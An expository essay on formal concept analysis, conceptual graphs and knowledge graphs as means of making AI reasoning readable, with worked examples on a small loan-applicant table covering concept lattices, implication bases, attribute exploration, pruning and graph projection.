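# Formal concept analysis and conceptual graphs as ways to make machine reasoning readable to people

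## The three kinds of graph and the claim made for them

Formal concept analysis, conceptual graphs and knowledge graphs are three ways to write down knowledge as a diagram of points connected by lines. Formal concept analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that turns a table of objects and their attributes into an ordered diagram of concepts. Conceptual graphs are a notation for logic in which a statement is written as a labelled network. A knowledge graph stores facts, each as a link between two entities. Researchers have proposed all three as ways to make artificial intelligence less opaque, because a person could check a system's knowledge or reasoning if it took the form of such a diagram. This works only if the system reasoned with the diagram and reading it helps people judge the system.

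### What each graph looks like

Formal concept analysis starts from a *formal context*, a table that records which objects have which attributes. Its founder, the Darmstadt mathematician Rudolf Wille, liked to explain it with bodies of water. The table in Wille (2005), *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*, has 22 English words as rows and eight attributes as columns, with a cross wherever a word has an attribute. "Lake", "sea", "tarn", "pool" and "lagoon" all have crosses for natural, stagnant and constant. No other word has all three attributes, and the five words have no other attribute in common. A pair of sets that fit each other in this way is a *formal concept*. "Lake" and "sea" alone don't form one with these attributes, because the other three words have them too.

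The *concept lattice* consists of all the formal concepts of a context, ordered from general to specific. A *line diagram* draws the lattice with a point for each concept and lines leading up from specific concepts to more general ones. A reader finds a concept's objects by following the lines down from its point, and its attributes by following them up. In Wille's drawing, lines lead up from "artificial" to "inland" and to "constant", so every artificial body of water in the table is also inland and constant. A rule like this, which holds without exception in the context, is called an *implication*.

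Most real data are grades or numbers, which someone first has to turn into crosses, a step called *scaling*. Mineau, Stumme and Wille (1999), in *Conceptual Structures Represented by Conceptual Graphs and Formal Concept Analysis*, scale a consumer test of coffee machines into a context of 14 machines and 20 attributes, such as "< 100 DM" and "high coffee quality". They chose the attributes to suit a buyer, and they point out that a market analyst might need different ones, since the diagram can show only what the chosen attributes record.

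A conceptual graph looks more like a diagram of a sentence. Sowa (2008), in *Conceptual Graphs*, draws "John is going to Boston by bus" as four boxes and three circles. The boxes hold concepts: a person named John, an act of going, a city named Boston and a bus. The circles hold relations that link the act of going to the other three boxes, with John as its agent, Boston as its destination and the bus as its instrument. The graph translates into a logical formula, which asserts that there is an act of going and a bus for which these relations hold. Because conceptual graphs translate into logic, unlike ordinary sketches with boxes and arrows, a program can establish that one graph entails another, for instance by *projection*, a mapping of one graph into the other.

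The university example in Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, illustrates a knowledge graph. Bob is a researcher, Mike is a professor, Bob collaborates with Mike, and Mike is Bob's supervisor. Each fact is a link from one entity to another, labelled with the name of a relation. An *ontology* adds general statements about the types, in this case that every professor is a researcher with a tenured position and every researcher is a person with a PhD. A program can combine the facts with these statements to derive that Mike has a PhD, although nobody entered that fact.

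### Where they came from

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce helped to invent the algebraic notation that modern predicate logic descends from, but he was never satisfied with it. From 1882, as Sowa recounts in *Semantic Networks*, he looked for a graphic notation more like the diagrams of organic chemistry. His first attempts could express only that things exist and that several statements are all true. In 1897 he added an oval that negates whatever is inside it. By nesting ovals he could also express "if", "or" and "every", and he called the resulting notation existential graphs.

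Peirce was unusually clear about what the graphs were for. In Peirce's *Lowell Lecture II* (1903) he told his audience that the system should split reasoning into its smallest steps, so that each step could be examined by itself. He expressly did not mean it to make reasoning faster; for that, he said, one would want a notation that compresses many steps into one. Elsewhere he described how the graphs work in use. A person sets down the premises, makes erasures and insertions under three simple rules, and then, in the words of Peirce's manuscript in *Existential Graphs*, "will read before his eyes a necessary conclusion". Here the person who draws is also the reasoner, and the diagram is the reasoning. There is nothing behind it that it could misreport. (There is a price, which matters later: a notation that multiplies steps also multiplies what there is to read.)

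Computer scientists came to graphs by a different route. In 1956 Richard Richens, who worked on machine translation, proposed a "semantic net" of language-independent ideas, and by 1961 Margaret Masterman's group in Cambridge was building a dictionary on a lattice of 100 primitive concept types. These early networks could not express all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "some" and "every", and critics in the 1970s attacked them for this. John Sowa, then at IBM, published his first version of conceptual graphs in 1976 as an intermediate language between questions in English and a relational database. In his 1984 book he adopted Peirce's oval, redrawn as a rectangle, which let the graphs express all of first-order logic.

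Formal concept analysis came out of mathematics rather than computing. Wille thought that lattice theory, the study of a certain kind of ordered structure, had accumulated many results but had too few connections to anything outside it. Wille's *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (1982, reprinted 2009) proposed to interpret the theory as concretely as possible, partly to "promote better communication between lattice theorists and potential users". He did this by reading abstract lattices as hierarchies of concepts.

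The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back at least to 1972, but it came into common use only after Google used it to name part of its search engine in 2012. Large collections such as DBpedia already existed by then. DBpedia extracts its facts automatically from the summary boxes of Wikipedia articles. Programs query such collections, and hardly anyone reads them from end to end. Sowa observes that RDF, the web standard in which many of them are stored, has the same two logical operators as Peirce's relational graphs of 1882, "and" and "there is".

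### What the authors claim, and on what evidence

Wille stated his thesis in its most general form in 2005, writing that the aim and meaning of mathematics ultimately lie in its ability to support rational communication between people. He argued that people grasp reality through concepts, judgements and conclusions, and that mathematical thinking, as an abstraction from this logical thinking, can support both the thinking and the communication that depends on it. Because judgements and conclusions presuppose concepts, a mathematical theory of concepts should be able to give the same support.

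This establishes at most that the diagrams could help. To show that formal concepts fit human ones, Wille goes through a psychological theory by Thomas Bernhard Seiler aspect by aspect and finds correspondences. His examples use real data. In one, 48 children and young people explained in interviews why goods differ in price. The line diagram shows size and beauty as reasons specific to the ten- and eleven-year-olds, while production costs and supply and demand dominate at eighteen and nineteen. The example illustrates well what a trained reader can learn from a lattice, but the interviews tested the young people's ideas about prices, and nobody in the example had to read the diagram.

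Mineau, Stumme and Wille brought the two older traditions together. The shared concerns they list include using diagrams to support communication, a focus on conceptual structures, an orientation towards Peirce's pragmatism, and the aim of representing and processing knowledge. They also note that a conceptual graph is meant as a model that simulates structures and events in a possible world, whereas formal concepts are artefacts meant to support human thinking and argument and are not claimed to be realistic models.

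The evidence in that paper consists of worked examples and reported applications. Therapists used line diagrams to show patients with bulimia the results of their own repertory grids, a kind of structured interview about how a person sees the people around them. According to Mineau and colleagues, the diagrams were small enough for the patients to understand and still contained everything in the grid. They also mention a similar use for data on pollution in Lake Ontario, and an implemented system with 600,000 objects. From such cases they conclude that people without higher mathematics accept the method because it makes the data visible. They may well be right, but people can accept a method without reading its diagrams correctly, and Mineau and colleagues report no comparison with patients who saw the same grid as a plain table.

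In all of these applications, a diagram conveys information between people, or to a person from a table that somebody compiled. The claim for present AI systems differs because the process behind the diagram is one the reader cannot see. Ehnemark (2025) makes this claim for large language models in *Bridging Human Cognition and AI*. He argues that people now interact with these models mainly through unstructured text, which leads to misunderstandings and gives little insight into how the AI reasons. He proposes a "Hierarchical Conceptual Graph Model", which arranges knowledge in explicit hierarchies, and a protocol with its own markup language, KML, through which people and models exchange structured content. In his account, this improves transparency by aligning the model's content with the structures of human cognition. Ehnemark reports no experiment on readers or models in his abstract,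 where he presents the improvement as a property of the design.

The public documentation of Knowing, an application whose markup language has the same name and abbreviation, shows what such an exchange consists of. Its developers fine-tuned a language model to read and write KML. In one of their examples, the user's program sends a small tree with a node "Lion" and asks for the animal's diet. The model returns the tree with a new node, "Eating", which contains the sentence that lions primarily eat large mammals. A user can see at once what the model added and where. However, the node stores the sentence whole, whereas Sowa would have broken it up into an eater, an act and a thing eaten. The specification therefore offers no way to translate that content into logic or prove anything from it. The format also has no field for how the model arrived at the sentence.

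### Explicit, faithful, legible

Much of the trouble comes from the word "transparent", which covers at least three properties. A representation is *explicit* if the knowledge is written out in it, so that a person or a program can point to a particular item. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output. A representation is *legible* if its intended readers can draw correct conclusions from it. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, but researchers tend to ask for all three together. For example, Confalonieri and Guizzardi quote a definition of explainable knowledge-enabled systems that requires a representation of domain knowledge and also "user-comprehensible" explanations of the system's "mechanistic functioning".

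An explicit representation can still be hard to read. Siklósi (2025) writes in *Hierarchical Knowledge Graphs and their Application* that knowledge graphs suit AI applications but can be hard for people to navigate when they have many elements, and he proposes a new type of diagram for this reason. Notation can also be an obstacle. Sowa translates the sentence about John and the bus into the notation that Gottlob Frege devised in 1879, which has no sign for "and" or "there is". In English, the result begins "It is false that for every x and y" and continues with a chain of nested ifs. It is logically equivalent to the drawing with four boxes, so a machine can use it just as well, but most people would struggle to follow it. How much good drawing can help is disputed. Wille (1984), in *Line diagrams*, thought that a graded form of line diagram could make hierarchies of several hundred concepts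 visible.

An explanation can have either faithfulness or legibility without the other. A complete record of the arithmetic that a neural network performs on one input is perfectly faithful but useless to a loan officer. Now suppose that the network turns down an applicant because of her postcode, and that a separate program then searches a knowledge graph for something that connects her to the refusal. It finds a short credit history, a link from short histories to missed payments, and a link from missed payments to refusal. Every fact in this chain may be true, and the officer understands it easily and is satisfied. The explanation is *plausible*, meaning that it convinces a human reader, but it is wrong about why the network refused her. This combination is the dangerous one because a clearer drawing makes the error more persuasive.

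A faithful explanation need not be reassuring. If a system reasons from a false statement in its graph, an explanation that includes that statement is still faithful, and it is useful because it lets someone find the mistake.

### Reasoning on the graph, or a graph added afterwards

Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe two broad approaches to explanation, and the difference between them is crucial for the graphs discussed here. One approach extracts a simpler stand-in from a finished model that approximates what the model does. The other builds explicit knowledge into the system, often in combination with statistical learning.

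In the example of Bob and Mike, a program can use the graph to answer whether Bob collaborates with anyone who has a PhD. It follows the link from Bob to Mike, finds that Mike is a professor, applies the statements about professors and researchers, and answers yes. Those steps are its explanation, and it could not follow them without the link between Bob and Mike. Suppose a language model that was never given the graph also answers yes, perhaps because people at universities usually work with someone who has a doctorate. A second program then draws the path from Bob through Mike to the PhD and prints it under the answer. The two explanations look identical, but deleting the link would not change the language model's answer. The second path is a *post-hoc explanation*, one produced for a model that did not use it to reach its output.

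A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, just as an electrician can draw a correct wiring plan of an old house, but somebody has to check it against the model it explains. A common first check is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the explanatory model gives the same output as the original. High fidelity helps but is not enough, because the two models can reach the same output for different reasons. If a network decides loans by postcode, and applicants with low incomes mostly live in the same few postcodes, an explanatory model that uses only income will agree with the network on nearly every loan while giving the wrong reason for each.

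Systems with a built-in graph have their own weakness. A classifier may reason strictly through a concept lattice but get its attributes from a neural network, which decides whether an image "has wings" without showing how. The explanation is then faithful from the attributes onward, but it does not cover how the network assigned them. Many current systems are hybrids of another kind, in which a program retrieves facts from a knowledge graph and adds them to a language model's input. The model may use those facts or answer from what it learned in training, and the graph's place before the answer in the pipeline does not show which it did.

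### What kind of evidence would settle it

We can use mathematics to answer questions about the explicit part, such as whether a line diagram preserves everything in its table or whether each conclusion drawn from a graph follows. The results hold for every table or graph that meets the definitions, and no experiment could improve on them, but they don't show where the table came from.

Measuring faithfulness requires computational tests on trained models, and the informative tests interfere with the system. Researchers remove or falsify the part of the graph that the explanation cites and check whether the output changes as it should. If the graph was built after the model, they instead alter the model features that the graph is supposed to describe.

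Only tests with readers can show whether a diagram is legible. An experimenter can give some people a diagram and others the same information as a table or text, then ask both groups questions with known answers. Even a good result doesn't show whether the diagram helps people oversee an AI system. Testing that requires an experiment in which the system is sometimes wrong, and which measures *trust calibration*, or how well people accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. An explanation fails this test if it makes people agree with the system more often whether the system is right or wrong, even if they like the explanation.

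Reports from working systems, such as those that Mineau and colleagues collected, show that somebody could build a system of realistic size and that people kept using it. Without a comparison group or a record of users' mistakes, these reports are weak evidence that anyone read the diagrams correctly, and even weaker evidence that a system's diagram matched its reasoning.

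## What the mathematics of concept lattices guarantees

A concept lattice preserves everything in its table, and every finite table has a shortest complete list of the rules that hold in it. Both results are theorems, and a small case shows how they work and where they stop. Suppose that four people have applied to a bank for a loan, and that someone has recorded the following:

| Applicant | Steady income | Owns home | Approved | Prior default |
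|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | |
| B | × | | × | |
| C | × | × | | × |
| D | | | | × |

A blank means that the applicant lacks the attribute, so the blanks here mean that the bank refused C and D and that neither A nor B has ever defaulted on a debt. A formal context has no sign for "unknown". Borchmann (2012) points out in *A General Form of Attribute Exploration* that it requires complete knowledge of which objects have which attributes.

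### From the table to eight concepts

Formal concepts are defined using two operations, called the *derivation operators*. For a set X of applicants, X′ is the set of attributes that all of them have. For a set Y of attributes, Y′ is the set of applicants who have all of them. A and C share only a steady income and a home, so {A, C}′ = {income, home}. No one else has both, so {income, home}′ = {A, C}. Because each set can be derived from the other, the pair is a formal concept.

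Most sets change when derived twice. The first derivation takes {home} to the applicants {A, C}, and the second takes {A, C} to {income, home}, which includes income because both home owners have it. The result of this double derivation, written Y″, is the *closure* of Y, and a set is *closed* if it equals its own closure.

Wille lists three laws for these operators: enlarging a set can only shrink its derivation, every set lies inside its closure, and deriving three times gives the same result as deriving once. It follows that closing a set a second time adds nothing, and that (Y′, Y″) is a formal concept for any set of attributes Y. A program can therefore find all the concepts by closing every set of attributes.

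By hand it is quicker to compare columns, because the applicants who share several attributes are those who appear in all of the corresponding columns. The columns of the loan table are {A, B, C} for income, {A, C} for home, {A, B} for approved and {C, D} for default. To these we add the group of all four applicants, who have no attribute in common. The home and approved columns overlap in {A}, home and default overlap in {C}, and approved and default don't overlap at all. Further comparisons produce no new groups, so there are eight concepts:

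| Applicants | Attributes they share |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | none |
| A, B, C | income |
| A, C | income, home |
| A, B | income, approved |
| C, D | default |
| A | income, home, approved |
| C | income, home, default |
| nobody | all four |

One concept lies below another in the lattice if its applicants are a subset of the other's, or equivalently if it has all of the other's attributes and possibly more. Wille's Basic Theorem on Concept Lattices states that any selection of concepts has a most general concept below all of them and a most specific concept above all of them. To find the one below, we take the applicants that the selected concepts have in common. The one above may include applicants who are in none of the selected concepts. For example, combining the concept of A with that of C and D gives the group {A, C, D}, which has no common attribute, so the most specific concept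 above both is that of all four applicants, including B.

The same theorem shows that a line diagram preserves all the information in the table. The diagram puts each applicant's name at the most specific concept that contains the applicant, and each attribute's name at the most general concept that has the attribute. B's name appears at the same point as "approved", and D's at the same point as "default". A reader could fill in all sixteen cells of the table by starting at each applicant's name and following the lines up. The diagram can't recover differences that scaling has already removed, such as the difference between a nurse's income and a surgeon's.

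### The shortest complete list of rules

Closure gives a direct test for implications. If X and Y are two sets of attributes, X → Y holds exactly when Y is part of X″. With four attributes there are 256 ways to choose X and Y, and 125 of them give a valid implication. In 81 of these, Y merely repeats something in X. The other 44 all follow from three rules:

- home → income
- approved → income
- income and default → home

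To find out what follows from a set of attributes, we look for a rule whose conditions are all in the set, add its conclusion, and repeat until nothing changes. If we start with {approved, default}, the second rule in the list adds income, and the last rule then adds home. "Approved and default → home" is therefore a valid implication. It is odd, though, because nobody in the table is both approved and in default, so there can be no exceptions to it. Wille calls such attributes incompatible.

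Checking all sixteen sets of attributes shows that the three rules are enough. Applying the rules leaves exactly eight of the sets unchanged, and these are the eight sets in the right-hand column of the list of concepts. The closure of a set is the smallest closed set that contains it. Since the rules and the table have the same closed sets, they give every set the same closure, so an implication follows from the rules exactly when it holds in the table.

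In 1986, Jean-Louis Guigues and Vincent Duquenne published a general method for larger tables, based on *pseudo-intents*. A pseudo-intent is a set of attributes that is not closed but contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-intent inside it. In the loan table these are {home}, {approved} and {income, default}. The set {home, default} isn't closed either, but it contains {home} without containing income, so the rule home → income already covers it. The *Duquenne–Guigues basis* has one rule for each pseudo-intent, from the pseudo-intent to its closure. Borchmann explains that every valid implication follows from this basis, and that no shorter list of rules has that property. Poelmans, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2013), in *Formal Concept Analysis in knowledge processing*, note that implications obey the same laws of inference as functional dependencies in relational databases, so the logic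 is well understood.

The shortest list of rules may not be the easiest to use. A reader has to chain two rules to find what follows from "approved and default", and in a large basis the chains can be much longer. *Experimental Study of Concise Representations of Concepts and Dependencies* (Buzmakov, Dudyrev and colleagues, 2022) also describes a basis from which every implication follows in a single step. For the loan table, that basis would have four rules, including the extra rule "approved and default → home". Someone who wants people to check a system's rules has to choose between fewer rules and shorter chains.

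### A valid rule need not be a reason

The rule "income and default → home" is based only on C, the one applicant with both a steady income and a prior default, who happens to own a home. In the terms that Alwersh and Kovács (2023) use for such rules in *Survey on attribute and concept reduction methods in formal concept analysis*, its *support* is one quarter, because one applicant in four has all three attributes. Its *confidence* is 100 per cent, because everyone who meets the conditions also owns a home. But no bank used this rule to make a decision. The rule doesn't include approval, and defaulting on a debt doesn't cause people to buy homes. It nevertheless has the same standing in the basis as the other two rules.

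The table doesn't show whether the bank used income as a lending criterion, although "approved → income" looks like one. These four rows could have come from a bank that ignored income and simply refused everyone with a prior default, or from one that required both a steady income and a clean record. The table also can't express the rule "no default → approved", because the absence of a cross is not an attribute. To express it, someone would have to add a "no default" column, whose crosses would exactly match those under "approved". The most plausible explanation of the bank's decisions is therefore missing from the lattice because of how somebody chose the columns.

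Random tables show the same thing on a larger scale. Buzmakov and colleagues took four small real data sets and scrambled them in two ways, either scattering the same number of crosses at random across the table or shuffling each column separately. They note that no rule or concept in such a table can mean anything. Yet each scrambled table still has a concept lattice and a complete, minimal basis of rules, and these structures were usually more complex than those of the real data.

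### Asking an expert about the missing cases

If we know that a table includes every combination of attributes that can occur, any rule that holds in the table holds in general. Wille gives a context of seven triangles with eight attributes such as "acute", "isosceles" and "right-angled". Every possible triangle has the same combination of these attributes as one of the seven, so the rule that every equilateral triangle is acute holds for all triangles. We can't assume that a table of four loan applicants is complete in this way, so a rule that holds in it may fail for other applicants.

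*Attribute exploration* goes beyond the recorded cases. An algorithm proposes a rule that holds in the table so far and doesn't follow from the rules already accepted. An expert either accepts the rule or supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. This continues until no such rules remain.

Suppose a loan officer acts as the expert and accepts both "home → income" and "approved → income". The algorithm's next question is whether every applicant with a steady income and a prior default owns a home. She remembers applicant E, who had a steady income and a default, rented a flat and got no loan. With E in the table, the rule fails, and its confidence drops from 100 to 50 per cent. The lattice gains a ninth concept, which consists of C and E with the attributes income and default.

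The next question is whether every *approved* applicant with a steady income and a prior default owns a home. The table has no such applicant, so the rule holds there only because nothing tests it. If the bank never lends to people who have defaulted, the officer accepts the rule and the exploration ends. If she can think of somebody who got a loan despite a default and without owning a home, that person becomes the sixth row.

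Borchmann states that this procedure always ends, that the expert never has to answer a question whose answer follows from her earlier answers, and that she has to accept the smallest possible number of rules. Borchmann also states that, at the end, the implications that hold in the enlarged table are exactly those she would confirm. *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021) adds that the table contains a counterexample for every implication that is not valid.

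The theorem requires that each of the expert's counterexamples violate the rule in question and that none violate a rule she confirms. An expert can meet these consistency requirements and still be wrong. The loan officer, for example, accepted "home → income", perhaps forgetting retired home owners who live on their savings. The algorithm can't detect such mistakes, so the theorem guarantees only a complete and minimal list of what she believes, including any mistakes.

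She must also know a great deal. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) calls it an impractical limitation that the expert must know the whole domain, with every attribute and any possible object. Several variants relax this requirement. In Borchmann's general form, a counterexample need only be complete enough to refute the rule, so the officer could have cited E without knowing whether E got the loan. *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (2022) extends the method to groups of experts who each know only part of the domain and disagree.

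*Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (Yang and Lee, 2026) used three small language models to answer the questions for a group of rare diseases that affect coordination. Its reference table has 122 diseases, 160 symptoms and other findings, and 1,398 crosses taken from curated medical annotations. The models had no access to this table. For each proposed rule, the program retrieved passages from short definitions of the diseases, and the model answered yes-or-no questions about them. The program tried up to ten possible counterexamples and accepted the rule if it could confirm none of them.

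The results were poor by the standard of the classical guarantee. Yang and Lee score them by F1, which combines the share of proposed items that are right with the share of right items that the system found. A perfect score is 1. When the exploration began with ten attributes, the scores were between 0.29 and 0.52 for individual crosses and between 0.22 and 0.30 for implications. Yang and Lee explain that implications score lower because one wrong cross can change whether several implications hold. Some of the errors may be due to the texts and not to the models, because the reference table includes a symptom if its name occurs somewhere in the collection, but the definition of a particular disease may not mention it.

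Yang and Lee do not claim that their system produces a complete basis. The classical result requires a reliable expert and a fixed set of attributes, whereas their system adds attributes as it runs. When a later case conflicts with an accepted rule, the system rechecks the cell and logs the conflict, but it doesn't withdraw the rule. They do claim that every accepted rule, counterexample and correction is recorded for inspection. This is useful, and better than having a model write a hierarchy in one go. But the record only shows what the model answered, so a person with medical knowledge still has to check whether the answers are true.

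### How large a lattice gets

The attributes of a concept determine its objects and vice versa. A table therefore can't have more concepts than there are sets of attributes or sets of objects. If n is the number of attributes or the number of objects, whichever is smaller, the limit is 2 to the power of n. The loan table has 8 concepts, and its limit is 16.

Some tables reach the limit. Suppose each of four applicants lacks a different one of four attributes and has the other three. Any group of applicants shares the attributes that nobody in the group lacks. Different groups therefore share different attributes, so each of the sixteen groups, including the empty one, forms a concept. *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions* (2018) gives the general result that a table of this kind with n attributes has 2 to the power of n concepts and no pseudo-intents. Such a table has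 the largest possible diagram, but its basis is empty because there are no rules to find.

The lattice can also be much smaller than the basis. If each of 100 objects has a single attribute of its own, the lattice has only 102 concepts: one for each object, one at the top and one at the bottom. But no object has two attributes, so the basis needs a separate rule to exclude each pair of attributes, which makes 4,950 rules. Buzmakov and colleagues mention such tables as a case where the basis is hard to interpret. Whether a diagram or a list of rules is easier to survey therefore depends on the data.

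There is no known shortcut for finding out in advance how many concepts a table has. Sakurai (2021), in *On formal concepts of random formal contexts*, cites a proof that counting them belongs to the hardest class of counting problems, and then studies the average case. In Sakurai's model, each of n items becomes an object or an attribute with equal probability, and each cell has an even chance of a cross. For large n, the average number of concepts exceeds n to the power of log n, which eventually outgrows every polynomial. Sakurai's proof only indicates that n above ten billion is large enough, so the result may not hold for a table with a few hundred rows. Even so, real tables of moderate size can have a great many concepts. *Relevant Attributes in Formal Contexts* (2018) reports 238,710 for a well-known mushroom data set that it describes as small. Poelmans and colleagues found that 9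 per cent of the 1,072 papers they surveyed from 2003 to 2011 dealt with scaling the method to larger and more complex data.

The number of rows and columns is a poor guide to the size of the lattice. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) built lattices for three image collections to train classifiers. The objects are image classes, such as kinds of animal, and the attributes are typical features, visible or otherwise.

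| Data set | Classes | Attributes | Cells with a cross | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 50 | 85 | 36.8% | 64,315 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 700 | 2.3% | 915 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 700 | 2.6% | 1,593 |

CIFAR100 has twice as many classes as AwA2 and more than eight times as many attributes, yet its lattice is about one-seventieth the size. Both tables contain roughly 1,600 crosses, but CIFAR100's are spread over 70,000 cells, compared with 4,250 for AwA2.

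Density matters because a new concept arises when a group of objects has a combination of attributes in common that no larger group shares. If the crosses were scattered at random in the dense AwA2 table, two classes would share roughly 11 to 12 attributes on average, three classes about four, and four classes between one and two. Many groups would therefore have attributes in common, and these would often differ from group to group. Two CIFAR100 classes would share only about 0.4 attributes on average, so most pairs would have nothing in common and would all lead to the same concept at the top of the lattice. Similar animals share more attributes than they would at random, but the contrast between the two tables remains. Adding crosses doesn't always add concepts, since a completely full table has just one.

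Vemuri and colleagues argue that real tables of classes and attributes are typically sparse, with crosses in less than a tenth of the cells, and that lattices therefore grow moderately in practice. Two of their three tables, CIFAR100 and ImageNet-100, are this sparse. Experts annotated the classes in the third, AwA2, but the attributes for the two sparse tables came from the language model GPT-3, which was asked to list the most important features for recognising each class. A list made for one class at a time may leave out features that the class shares with others. Some blanks may therefore mean only that a feature wasn't listed, while the lattice treats every blank as meaning that the class lacks the feature. The CIFAR100 lattice could be small partly because its table is incomplete.

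Computing power was not the obstacle in any of these cases. The AwA2 lattice took 37 seconds to build, and the CIFAR100 lattice took two seconds. A person would need longer just to look at 64,315 points, and whether people read such diagrams correctly is a separate question.

### What pruning hides

The mildest remedy is to remove attributes that the lattice can do without. Alwersh and Kovács give an example of a table with six attributes, four of which are enough to produce a lattice of the same shape. One attribute is redundant because the objects that have it are exactly those that have both of two other attributes. Another two have identical columns, so either can be removed. However, the reader no longer sees the names of the removed attributes. If a bank's table had identical columns for "low income" and "lives in the northern district", an analyst who kept only the first would remove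 the sign that district might be involved.

An *iceberg lattice* keeps only the concepts that cover at least a chosen share of the objects. If we set the limit at half of the four original loan applicants, five concepts remain and three disappear. This removes the accidental rule about income, default and home, which rested on one person. It also removes the concept of C, who has a steady income and a home but got no loan. Someone checking the bank for unfair refusals would want to look at C first. Worse, the pruned diagram no longer has a point below both "income" and "default", so a reader who follows the usual rules will wrongly conclude that no applicant has both.

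*Stability* measures how far a concept depends on particular objects. It is the fraction of all subgroups of the concept's objects that have exactly the concept's attributes in common. For example, A and B share a steady income and approval. Of the four subgroups of {A, B}, counting the empty one and the whole, two share exactly these attributes, {B} and {A, B}, so the stability is one half. A, B and C share only a steady income. Two of their eight subgroups, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, share exactly that attribute, so the stability is one quarter.

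If we drop every concept with a stability below 0.3, the approved applicants therefore keep their point in the diagram, while the larger group with a steady income loses its point. The concept of the home owners is dropped too, because it depends on both A and C. The reader can then no longer see the connection between the approved applicants and C, the one person with the same steady income whom the bank turned down. The limit of 0.3 is arbitrary, as was the limit of one half for the iceberg, and no theorem about lattices determines either.

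## What conceptual graphs and knowledge graphs can prove

A formal context records which applicants have which attributes, but not links between people. Suppose Bo has promised to repay Ann's loan if she doesn't. The loan table can give Ann a cross for "has a guarantor", but the cross doesn't record that the guarantor is Bo. Conceptual graphs and knowledge graphs store that link. The simplest conceptual graphs can express "and" and "there is" but not "not" or "every". With these, a program can in principle prove everything that follows from the stored statements, and each proof is a drawing that a person can check line by line. When graphs can express more, proofs are harder for the program to find and for a person to check.

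### A fact, a question and a mapping

*Extensions of Simple Conceptual Graphs* (Baget and Mugnier, 2011) defines a simple conceptual graph over a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary lists concept types such as "applicant", relation types such as "guaranteed by", and the names of individuals. It also arranges the types in a hierarchy, so a bank can record once that every applicant and every home owner is a person.

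The graph itself has two sorts of node. A *concept node* has a type and sometimes a name. "Applicant: Ann" stands for Ann, while "Person" without a name stands for some unspecified person. A *relation node* has a relation type and numbered edges that lead to concept nodes. For "guaranteed by", edge 1 leads to the borrower and edge 2 to the guarantor. The statement that applicant Ann is guaranteed by home owner Bo takes three nodes:

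`Applicant: Ann ──1── (guaranteed by) ──2── Home owner: Bo`

To translate this into first-order logic, we write one small statement for each node and join them with "and":

Applicant(Ann) ∧ HomeOwner(Bo) ∧ GuaranteedBy(Ann, Bo)

An unnamed node becomes a variable with "there is" in front of it. The question "Is some person guaranteed by some person?" is therefore also a graph, with two unnamed nodes, and its formula is

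∃x ∃y (Person(x) ∧ Person(y) ∧ GuaranteedBy(x, y))

The hierarchy contributes formulas such as ∀x (Applicant(x) → Person(x)), which means that every applicant is a person.

To answer the question, a program looks for a projection from the question into the fact. It has to send every node of the question to a node of the fact, keep the edges and their numbers, and arrive each time at a label that is the same or more specific. Here it succeeds:

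| Node in the question | Node in the fact | Why the match is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person (edge 1) | Applicant: Ann | every applicant is a person, and "some person" can be Ann |
| guaranteed by | guaranteed by | same relation, with edge 1 to Ann and edge 2 to Bo |
| Person (edge 2) | Home owner: Bo | every home owner is a person, and "some person" can be Bo |

Each row corresponds to a step in a logical proof. Applicant(Ann) and the hierarchy give Person(Ann), HomeOwner(Bo) gives Person(Bo) in the same way, and the relation node gives GuaranteedBy(Ann, Bo). Ann and Bo therefore satisfy the conditions in the question. Anyone who can follow lines and look up types can check this without knowing logic. The explanation is also faithful, because the program answers yes by finding this mapping. But this mapping may not be the only reason for the answer. If Cy also guarantees Ann, a second mapping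 exists, and the answer would still be yes without Bo's link.

By contrast, "Is some home owner guaranteed by some person?" has no projection into this fact. Only Bo could be the home owner, but edge 1 leads to Ann.

Larger mappings can be harder to accept at a glance. *Visual Reasoning with Graph-based Mechanisms*, by Chein, Mugnier and Croitoru, gives the example of a query for a boy and a girl from his family who are each connected with a red toy. The stored fact is that John is Eva's brother and that Eva is holding a red teddy bear that belongs to John. The program maps both toys in the query to this one bear. It can show the mapping as a series of small changes to the query graph, in which it replaces each label with the more specific one from the fact, merges the two bears, and deletes the duplicate link to the colour red. A reader who expected two toys will see at the merge that both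 are the same bear.

The answer is still correct, since "there is an x and there is a y" doesn't require x and y to differ. For the same reason, an applicant who signed as her own guarantor would count as an answer to the bank's question. The question would exclude her only if it had an extra relation node marking the two people as different.

Chein and Mugnier's group runs the search directly on the graphs to provide such explanations. Chein and colleagues argue that if a separate theorem prover worked on the translated formulas, the reasoning would become a black box to the user. That goes a little too far, because a prover can print its proof. But the proof would be in formulas the user never entered, so she would have to learn the translation or trust it.

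### When a mapping must exist, and what it costs to find

A method of proof is *sound* if everything it proves follows from the premises, and *complete* if it can prove everything that follows from them. A graph is in *normal form* if no named individual appears in more than one concept node. Michel Chein and Marie-Laure Mugnier published the central result on projection in 1992. As Baget and Mugnier state it, a question Q projects into the normal form of a graph G exactly when the formulas for G and for the hierarchy together entail the formula for Q.

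Projection is complete only when the graph is in normal form, though it is sound either way. Suppose one file contains the graph about Ann and Bo, and another has a separate node for Ann, which a relation node links to her employer. A user asks whether any person has both a guarantor and an employer. The answer is yes, but the question has a single person node with both relations attached, and neither Ann node has both, so there is no projection until the program merges the two nodes.

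Merging is quick, but it matches nodes by name. If the second file calls her "A. Lee", the two nodes stay separate, and logically they may or may not be the same person. The theorem can't resolve this, because somebody has to decide which names refer to the same person before the reasoning starts.

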